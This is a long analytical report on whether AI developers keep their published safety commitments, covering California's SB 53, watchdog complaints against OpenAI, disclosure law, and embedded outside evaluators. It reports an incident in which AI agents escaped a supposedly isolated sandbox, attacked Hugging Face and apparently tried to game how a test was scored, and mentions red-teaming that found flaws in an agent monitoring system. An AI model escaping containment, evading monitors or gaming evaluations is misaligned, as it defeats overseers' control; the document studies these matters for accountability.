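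The claim of ambiguity has some independent support. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post from before the dispute, says that a High cyber rating triggers misalignment safeguards, among other things, for large-scale internal use, but qualifies this with "probably". But Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me", and Gallagher reports that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed with him.

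Even if OpenAI's interpretation is right, its evidence on autonomy was weak. It acknowledged in the same card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. It also applied opposite standards to the two abilities, rating the model High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold, but treating the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability. A company will seldom detect an ability it can't reliably test for, so a rule that applies only after detection will seldom apply.

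Some results in the card point toward autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in the security firm Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI's proxy tests had not shown long-range autonomy and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

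The effect of OpenAI's ambiguity argument would depend on the charge. If the state claimed that OpenAI had failed to follow its framework, a court would have to decide what the text required, and a sincere misreading wouldn't excuse the company. A sincere and reasonable reading would, however, be a complete defence to a claim that OpenAI had misled people about its compliance. The LessWrong post's "probably" would help OpenAI mostly against this second claim.

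The system card's introduction is more likely than the note to have misled readers. OpenAI wrote there that it was treating the model as High and "activating the associated safeguards". A reader who stopped there would assume that these included the safeguards against misalignment. Much later in the card, OpenAI explained that it monitored internal use only after the fact, and that this wouldn't be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal use.

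OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing its interpretation on the day of the release rather than waiting for someone to complain. But it had noticed the problem beforehand, and could have corrected the framework and given its reasons before releasing the model. An honest drafting error could plausibly explain the original wording, but it explains less well why OpenAI resolved the ambiguity in its own favour without a good test of the condition it relied on.

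### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's September complaint about missing risk tiers alleged at least three violations of SB 53 in 2026. The tiers come from the Frontier Governance Framework and run from one to three. According to Forlini, OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

The watchdog describes the tiers as a promise about every new model in four categories. The text of the framework is more guarded.

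| Question | What OpenAI wrote in May | What it published with the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Will it use tiers? | "Where appropriate and practicable" | No tiers |
| Cyber offence | Three defined tiers | A rating under the Preparedness Framework |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | Three defined tiers | Evaluations under the Preparedness Framework |
| Harmful manipulation | An "exploratory" approach, with no tiers defined | No tier |
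| Loss of control | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" | No tier, and no such category in the Preparedness Framework |
| Will it publish the results? | "Details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports | Test results, without tiers |

OpenAI never defined tiers for manipulation, so it can't have broken a promise to assign one. For cyber offence, the omission may be mostly about labels. The second tier is defined in nearly the same words as High in the older framework, so a reader can match the two scales. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", the level above High, which seems to correspond to the third tier.

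The serious gap is in loss of control, because there is no older rating to use instead. The second tier describes a model that can reliably evade detection, even by people who monitor its reasoning. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, many readers would have wanted to know whether OpenAI thought Astra had reached that tier. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, but Astra could have improved on Sol and still have reached the second tier.

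OpenAI defended its compliance by describing the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the law. That defence is weaker than the text of its own framework, where OpenAI wrote that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. If it did this for Astra, the tiers were arguably among the results that SB 53 requires it to summarise publicly. If it didn't, it needs to show why tiers weren't appropriate or practicable for that model.

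OpenAI has also endorsed disclosure in general terms. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* names public disclosure of risk assessments "and their results" as a core element of good state laws.

The omissions may have been innocent. OpenAI's legal staff oversee updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, while its system cards follow the categories of the older framework, so the people who wrote the cards may have kept using a familiar template that nobody had updated. Because the watchdog's analysis appeared only after Astra's release, this could explain the first omission and perhaps all three, but it couldn't explain leaving the tiers out of the next card.

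SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if each release counted once, or $9 million if each of the three categories with tiers counted separately. Gallagher gives OpenAI's value as $730 billion, so even $9 million would be about 0.001% of that.

### What the attorney general has done

In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. By mid-November the attorney general, Rob Bonta, had not announced a case over either of the Midas Project's complaints.

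Bonta's public actions concern the attack on Hugging Face and other cybersecurity incidents. When he served a subpoena on OpenAI, his office said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS that the company looked forward to providing information (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). The lawsuit that followed combines the claim about fraudulent business practices, described earlier, with a public nuisance claim, the Los Angeles Times reported.

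Those older laws have advantages for the state. The ban on fraudulent business practices has no exception for good faith. Its penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, but violations can add up if many people see a misleading statement. Under nuisance law, a court can order the company to change how it works, whereas SB 53's remedy for a breach of the framework is a fine. The state can use both, because SB 53's duties apply in addition to those under other laws.

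The attack also shows that the good-faith exception could be hard to apply. In its May framework's list of security measures, OpenAI wrote that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolated environments with limited outgoing connections. Its models got out two months later, but the sentence may still have been true, since a restriction can exist and fail. If it was misleading, whether the exception applied would depend on what OpenAI had done to check. In August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and other states wrote to OpenAI, arguing that the company had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated. Bonta's office alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". If the states are right, OpenAI's belief in its sandbox could have been sincere but unreasonable.

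The same attack reopened the February dispute. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported in July that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. The attack is evidence about OpenAI's safeguards in July, but it can't show what the framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex five months earlier.

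### Late notice

A government can also receive an accurate report too late to use it, as with OpenAI's delayed notice to Australia about the June 2026 access to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Until a notice arrives, officials still believe nothing has happened, even though nobody has told them anything false. How serious the delay was depends mainly on when someone at OpenAI first knew about the access and what officials could have done with the extra time.

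SB 53 wouldn't have required notice to Australia, because it requires developers to report incidents to California. They have 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of such an incident is narrow enough that a break-in exposing many people's private data might not qualify. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this behavior and the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

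These reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a summary that doesn't name the companies, so outsiders probably won't be able to tell which developer reported late.

Other places set shorter deadlines. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Suppose one of Larkfield's models breaks into a hospital network on 1 June 2027, and staff discover it on 10 June. If the break-in meets each definition of a reportable incident, Larkfield should report it to New York by 13 June, the EU by 15 June and California by 25 June.

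In each place, the time limit for reporting starts only when the company learns of the incident. If Larkfield's staff don't discover the break-in until September, a report that month is on time. This is fair to a company that couldn't have known earlier, but a deadline alone gives a careless company little reason to look for break-ins.

### Whether intent matters elsewhere

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, doesn't have to prove intent to show deception, so an honest error can qualify. The FTC has to show that a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, and that it is material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

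Intent matters more when the FTC seeks money. For a first violation, it can usually get an order to stop. To recover consumers' losses through its main remaining route, it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Because the FTC protects consumers rather than governments, it could act on a system card that helps sell a product, but probably not on a confidential letter to a ministry.

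In September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies.

New York's legislature originally took the narrowest approach. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 barred large developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements in or about their safety documents, so a careless misstatement would have been lawful. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

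Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model that "intentionally or negligently" breaks the rules of the EU's AI Act or gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when asked. A company that took reasonable care would have a defence against a fine, though the Commission could still require it to fix the problem.

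| Rule | Honest error after reasonable checks | Careless error | Deliberate lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, false statements | Exempt | Liable | Liable |
| SB 53, failing to follow the framework | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| FTC, deception | Liable, though usually not for money | Liable, with money possible | Liable, with money more likely |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025, false statements | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |
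| EU AI Act, fines | No fine | Fine possible | Fine possible |

The penalties differ far more than the standards do. An EU fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher. If Larkfield had revenue of $10 billion, a careless false answer to the Commission could cost it up to $300 million. The same statement in a Californian system card could cost it $1 million.

The rules also differ on statements that later become untrue. SB 53 requires developers to publish a new report when they deploy a new or substantially modified model, but imposes no general duty to correct an old one. OpenAI promises more in Europe. It wrote in its May framework that it will update its risk report for a model under the AI Act if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example after a serious incident. It will also consider every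 six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. After an attack like the one in July, European officials could receive a corrected report on a model while Californians still had only the original.

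## How outsiders check the claims

Outsiders can check a developer's safety claims by reading what it publishes, sending it questions, studying internal documents under a confidentiality agreement, or working inside the company. Better access gives them more evidence but also gives the company more control over who checks the claims and what they may publish. The table shows how well each method can reveal the five kinds of gap described at the start.

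| Kind of gap | Public documents | Questionnaires | Confidential documents | Work inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise too vague to test | Yes | Yes, and outsiders can ask for a definition | Yes | Yes |
| Clear promise broken | Only if the breach is visible, such as a missing report | Only if the company admits it | Yes, if the documents cover it | Yes, within the agreed scope |
| Report wrong from the start | Only if another public source contradicts it | Rarely | Often, by comparison with internal records | Yes, especially if outsiders can rerun tests |
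| Report that became wrong later | Rarely | Yes, if the company gives a current answer | Only up to the date of the documents | Yes, for as long as outsiders stay |
| Promise changed or withdrawn | Yes, from dated copies | Sometimes | Yes, and drafts may show the original meaning | Yes |

### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked the companies' own publications for evidence that they had kept these commitments.

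The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A company earned a point if it had published enough by the end of 2024 to show that it met the indicator, but leaks and news reports didn't count.

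Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording, so the amount of disagreement also roughly indicates how vague the promises were.

The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

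One version of the paper gives 22.9% for weight security in its results section and 17% in its abstract. The 17% must be right, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points and the two other companies that scored could have earned only one each. The total is therefore 8 points out of a possible 48.

A company may score zero on weight security because it does nothing or because it doesn't publish what it does. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything. A company may reasonably keep the details of its defences private, since a thief could use them. Some of the companies also develop few models of their own, so they may have little to protect. But three companies published enough to earn two points, so the need for secrecy doesn't fully excuse the 11 that earned none.

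A high score shows that a company disclosed something relevant, but not that it did it well. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many because they made no audio or image models to watermark. The researchers deliberately gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that contradicted it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research based on evidence up to the end of 2024, the year it disbanded the Superalignment team.

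Public documents are more useful for showing how little a promise requires. The companies had promised the White House that they would reward outsiders who reported flaws in their AI systems. In 2024 the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer, for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that a scheme could exclude many problems with the models and arguably still comply. Careful reading can also show that two texts do not match, as in the Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI.

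### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a questionnaire as well as public evidence. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Existential safety covers a company's preparation for AI that people might be unable to control.

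| Company | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F |
| xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral | F | F |

OpenAI could score 83% on the White House commitments and still get a C in the index because Wang and colleagues asked whether a company had published evidence of a practice, while the institute's experts judged how good the practice seemed. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Outsiders can verify such changes by comparing dated copies of the companies' policies.

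The questionnaire covers things that companies rarely publish, such as their financial ties to outside testers. Five of the nine companies answered it, but xAI, which had answered in the past, didn't this time. A company may also reply without answering the question, as OpenAI did when senators asked about share sales by former staff.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. A false answer could therefore raise a company's grade. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, about five weeks before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, so the grades couldn't reflect the attack.

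Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its experts share its concerns. This may have lowered the grades overall, but it explains the ranking less well, since a strict grader can still rank companies fairly. Readers can't check how much the experts disagreed, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, published every score with a justification.

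A few of the criteria are also open to question. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it would be safe. A company could disagree with that statement and still report its safety work accurately. These are only two of 37 indicators, though the experts could weight them as they wished.

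Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers choose the safeguards. This is a fair objection to grading Mistral on filters that customers control, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had not published a safety framework, which it could have done regardless of its customers' choices.

### What silence can show

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, found published safety results for only 31 of 857 releases by Chinese developers, or about 3.6%. This is good evidence that the developers usually don't publish safety results, but much weaker evidence that nobody tested the models. The figure would also be less striking if many of the releases were small variants of models the developers had already tested.

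In China, the government-linked research institute CAICT has run AI safety evaluations since April 2024, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Part of the 2026 testing covers the safety of models that write code. A developer might take part in such tests without publishing anything about them itself.

Outsiders can also test a released model without waiting for its developer. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined the capabilities, security and safeguards of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Such tests can contradict a claim about how a model behaves, but they can't show how much the developer spent on safety or whether it followed its own procedures before release.

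### Documents under confidentiality

A developer may show outside reviewers documents that it won't publish. For a review published in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk of its models sabotaging people's work. METR also received a draft critique of the report by one of Anthropic's own teams, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. METR could compare the report with the critique to see whether Anthropic had left out its own staff's doubts.

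The weakness is that the company chooses most of the documents reviewers see. If Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier, gave reviewers its test results but not the testers' notes, they might never learn about the time limit on the hacking tasks unless they knew enough to ask.

Readers also have to trust reviewers about evidence that readers can't see. In a review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used Anthropic's models. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

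Without a clear statement about redactions, readers can't tell a trivial deletion from one that would have changed their minds. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

### What six days inside OpenAI produced

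After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and Greenblatt, the outside researcher who later featured in the dispute over three dismissals, investigated the attack from inside OpenAI. They initially had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

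Their August report gave the public facts that would otherwise have been hard to get. About 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents had joined the attack, and the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The report also concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how OpenAI's test was scored.

The investigators had far more material than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. This unreliability matters more for the report's conclusion about motives than for its count of agents, which is easier to check against the logs.

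In October, METR reported on a later test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents. They found a number of new vulnerabilities. OpenAI could accurately report that it monitored most of its models' work without knowing about these flaws, so outsiders couldn't have found them by reading that claim more closely.

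### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised embedded evaluators in September. Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty might still report honestly, but a critical report could put Accenture's partnership with Anthropic at risk.

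The arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is more independent. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

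Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. Judging a model's risks may require some information that a company regards as a trade secret, so narrow categories for redaction won't prevent every dispute.

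METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. However, METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access and free use of their models. METR depends on developers' goodwill for this access, and an evaluator that expects to need access again next year has some reason to avoid conflict with developers.

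Anthropic gives its other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report but needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after that review.

Anthropic compared METR to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison fits METR's daily access better than its independence. A bank can't choose its inspectors or ask them to leave, whereas Anthropic chose METR and admitted it under a voluntary agreement.

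### The pilots at OpenAI

On 22 September, OpenAI set out seven principles for outside assessors. These included time to fix findings before publication, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This is sensible if a finding would help attackers. But a report published after the fix should state how long the flaw existed, or readers may think the safeguard had always worked.

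Of the four organisations OpenAI announced in November, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published some of the clearest terms. Its staff will spend six weeks inside OpenAI from early December, reviewing the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour. They can examine selected models and tests, read the models' unedited reasoning, and try some of their own evaluations. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access they request. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

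| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the people | What they may publish | Whether they can test the claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR takes no payment | Anthropic chose METR | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can dispute | Yes, with internal tools, but without most details of model architecture |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic chose Accenture | Less than METR, under terms still at an early stage | Plans include model evaluations and adversarial tests |
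| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers compute | OpenAI chose Transluce and approves its staff | Its findings on released models, with redactions | Partly, on the models and tests that OpenAI allows |

Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious limit, since experimental models carried out the Hugging Face attack. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit will receive the unredacted findings and has the power to halt a release, but the public would have to rely on the committee to act on a bad result.

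Apollo Research, another assessor, will send six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and it plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and set its own priorities within limits the two organisations agree on.

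Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but it is awkward for Goodfire to assess a company that might buy it.

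None of the four tasks includes checking how much compute OpenAI devotes to safety, so an assessor could spend months inside the company without learning whether it is keeping the 20% pledge. Checking the pledge would require access to budgets and workload logs, as in Dean and Larsen's proposal.

The pilots don't yet fulfil Altman's promise of employee-level access. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI calls the pilots a first phase, and Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027, so the promise is better described as unfinished than broken, especially if Altman set no deadline. A later claim by OpenAI that these pilots had fulfilled the promise would be misleading.

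Some of OpenAI's restrictions are reasonable. Assessors could expose trade secrets or help someone steal a model, and checking them for conflicts of interest makes their work more credible. It is harder to justify letting a company choose the assessors, the evidence they see and the employees they meet all at once. If those assessors find no problems, there may be none, or the problems may lie outside what the company agreed to show them.

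### Outside auditors under the accord and in Illinois

In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a commitment to outside auditors. OpenAI presented its November pilots partly as a way to meet it. The company described its obligation as "independent assessments of our safety controls" in the announcement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

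Assessing a company's controls can involve much less work than testing its claims. An auditor might confirm that Larkfield has a written rule to test the final version of every model. To check whether its system cards are accurate, the auditor would also have to pick several releases and compare the test logs with the versions that customers received. The accord isn't legally enforceable, so a company faces no penalty under it for choosing the easier kind of audit.

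Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028. A legal duty prevents a developer from stopping its audits after a bad result, but it doesn't by itself make the auditor independent. Independence depends on who may do the audit, who hires them and what they can see.

Financial auditing shows that a company can pay for its own audit without controlling it completely. In the United States, a committee of independent directors hires a listed company's auditor, and regulators restrict what other business the auditor and the company can do together. Under similar rules, Accenture probably could not serve as Anthropic's safety auditor, because the two companies have a joint business group.

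An annual audit can also come too late for people who rely on a claim during the year. If Larkfield's published figure for safety compute became outdated in February 2028 and the auditor did not report until January 2029, donors could go on believing it for eleven months.

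## Why the gaps last

Outside checks catch some of the gaps between what developers promise and what they do. A company could close many more itself, since its staff hold the records. Whether it does depends partly on who gains from a promise and who bears the burden of keeping it.

### Who gains and who pays

Companies start to benefit from a safety commitment the day they announce it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that many recruits joined the company because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. In a reply, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that candidates may praise the practice to look like a good fit, so rivals could overestimate how much it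 matters. Even so, developers have learned that such practices attract staff.

Investors may also reward a promise. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November, after Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The announcement may not explain the whole rise, because rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Any loss of sales from the delay will come months after the rise.

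Pledges also tend to benefit recruiters and fundraisers, while the people who run the budget or the launch schedule have to give something up to keep them, as happened with OpenAI's 20% compute pledge.

Climate pledges show that companies can gain more from announcing a commitment than they lose by missing it. In *Limited Accountability and Awareness of Corporate Emissions Target Outcomes* (2025), Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu followed 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. About 9% missed their targets, and another 31% stopped reporting on them. Announcing a target had improved a company's press coverage and environmental ratings, but missing one had no detectable effect on either.

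### When disclosure pays

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier, discovers that its website overstates its safety compute. Let K be the cost of correcting the figure now, L the added loss if somebody else finds the error after Larkfield has kept quiet, and p the chance of that happening. Considering only money, Larkfield gains by disclosing if

p × L > K

Suppose L is $50 million and K is $8 million. Silence is then cheaper than correcting if p is below 0.16. The expected cost of silence is $5 million when p is 0.1 and $15 million when p is 0.3.

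Small fines barely change the break-even point. Adding the $1 million maximum penalty under California's SB 53 to L lowers it from 16% to 15.7%. Whistleblower protection and outside evaluators can have a much larger effect because they raise p.

The answer also depends on how far ahead somebody looks. If the chance of discovery is 10% a year, it reaches 27% over three years, so the expected cost of silence is $13.6 million. A company that plans for three years should disclose, but a manager who expects to change jobs within a year has little reason to. Postponing a correction may also make it harder to make later, because K tends to grow: a correction next year would have to explain why Larkfield waited.

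The rule leaves out that people also correct errors because they think it's right. It would not easily explain why Anthropic told the public in 2024 that it had finished some tests three days late, which outsiders would probably never have discovered. But admitting a small lapse does a company little harm and makes it look honest, so K may have been close to zero.

### Choosing not to look

The same arithmetic can discourage a company from checking at all. Suppose Larkfield thinks its compute figure has a 50% chance of being wrong. A proper check costs $1 million. If the figure is wrong, outsiders have a 30% chance of finding out, and Larkfield would lose $20 million if they did. That loss is smaller than the $50 million for concealment because Larkfield could truthfully say it hadn't known.

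| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Don't check | 0.5 × 0.3 × $20 million | $3 million |
| Check, and correct any error | $1 million + 0.5 × $8 million | $5 million |
| Don't check, if courts and the public treat this as concealment | 0.5 × 0.3 × $50 million | $7.5 million |

Larkfield would disclose any error it found, but it saves money by not looking. That changes only if ignorance stops being an excuse.

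US courts in securities cases commonly describe recklessness as an extreme departure from ordinary care, where the speaker knew of the danger of misleading people or the danger was too obvious to miss. In a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*, the Supreme Court described a more serious state of mind called wilful blindness. A person is wilfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it, and the law treats them as if they knew it.

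Once an engineer at Larkfield has given a warning that would be easy to check, failing to check it probably becomes reckless. A manager who expects the engineer to be right and tells him to stop looking has gone beyond recklessness into wilful blindness.

OpenAI's executives were allegedly warned about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack. If the account is accurate, the company can't say that nobody had raised the problem. Whether its later assurances were reckless would depend on what the executives checked after hearing the warnings.

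### Policies kept apart from the work

Sociologists have long argued that an organisation's words and conduct can diverge even when nobody makes the calculations described above.

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many plans, departments and procedures because society expects them to. These bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work. When formal rules would get in the way, organisations keep them on paper and let staff carry on as before, a practice Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Goals stay vague, inspections stay light, and people assume that their colleagues are acting in good faith.

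James Westphal and Edward Zajac found support for this in a 2001 study of large US companies that announced plans to buy back shares. Many didn't follow through, especially where the chief executive had more power over the board. But decoupling doesn't always last. András Tilcsik (2010) studied a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted a budgeting system largely for show. To keep up appearances, it hired people who believed in the system, and they eventually put it into practice.

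For AI developers, the theory predicts safety frameworks that look alike, make broad promises and rarely change a budget or a launch date. OpenAI's compute pledge fits this prediction well. Evidence that frameworks had repeatedly stopped launches despite commercial pressure would count against the theory. Tilcsik's study also suggests that safety researchers hired partly for appearances could eventually change what the company does, if they stay and gain some power.

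### Exceptions that become the rule

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing seven people, after a seal in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan showed that each time they analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, they widened the range of what they considered normal. She called this the normalisation of deviance. She concluded that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, rather than knowingly breaking them to keep to the schedule.

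The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 looked very similar. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights that returned safely, and staff had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The official investigators drew the comparison, but Vaughan had advised them, so their report isn't an independent test of her account. Some evidence from Challenger also counts against it. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that built the boosters, warned six months before the accident that a failed seal could cost lives, and he and his colleagues opposed the launch the night before. At least some people still saw the danger but lacked the power to stop the flight.

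Vaughan's theory predicts that a developer will make a series of reasonable-looking decisions that each loosen a rule slightly. Anthropic (2026) describes something close to this on its page of past policies. After the late tests in 2024, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six because rushed tests were worse, which may well be right. It had also not designed some tests to establish a safety margin that its policy mentioned, and it dealt with this by noting the problem in the new policy. A single change of this kind could be learning or drift, but a long run of changes that all loosened the rules would point to drift.

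Anthropic's treatment of a different warning sign counts against the theory. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective. The company had committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, when staff could have just got used to the doubt.

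The theory would also be wrong about a case if internal messages showed that people called a risk unacceptable and went ahead anyway. They would have taken the risk knowingly, which is the explanation of Challenger that Vaughan's account was meant to replace.

### When a promise becomes a business decision

In *Ethical Fading* (2004), Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick argued that people stop noticing that a decision is a moral one because they deceive themselves through euphemisms, small steps and convenient views of who is responsible. For example, people can call a misleading sentence to a donor "messaging" or describe a broken promise as a change of priorities.

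In a 1999 experiment by Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick, participants played managers in an industry that had agreed to limit its pollution. Those who faced a weak penalty for breaking the agreement kept it less often than those who faced none, apparently because the penalty led them to treat the choice as a business matter. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found a similar effect outside the laboratory in 2000, when Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, and lateness didn't fall when the fine was dropped.

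Some psychologists claimed that merely reminding people of money makes them more selfish, but the finding held up poorly when others repeated the experiments on a larger scale. The framing of a decision may therefore affect behaviour less reliably than the theory requires.

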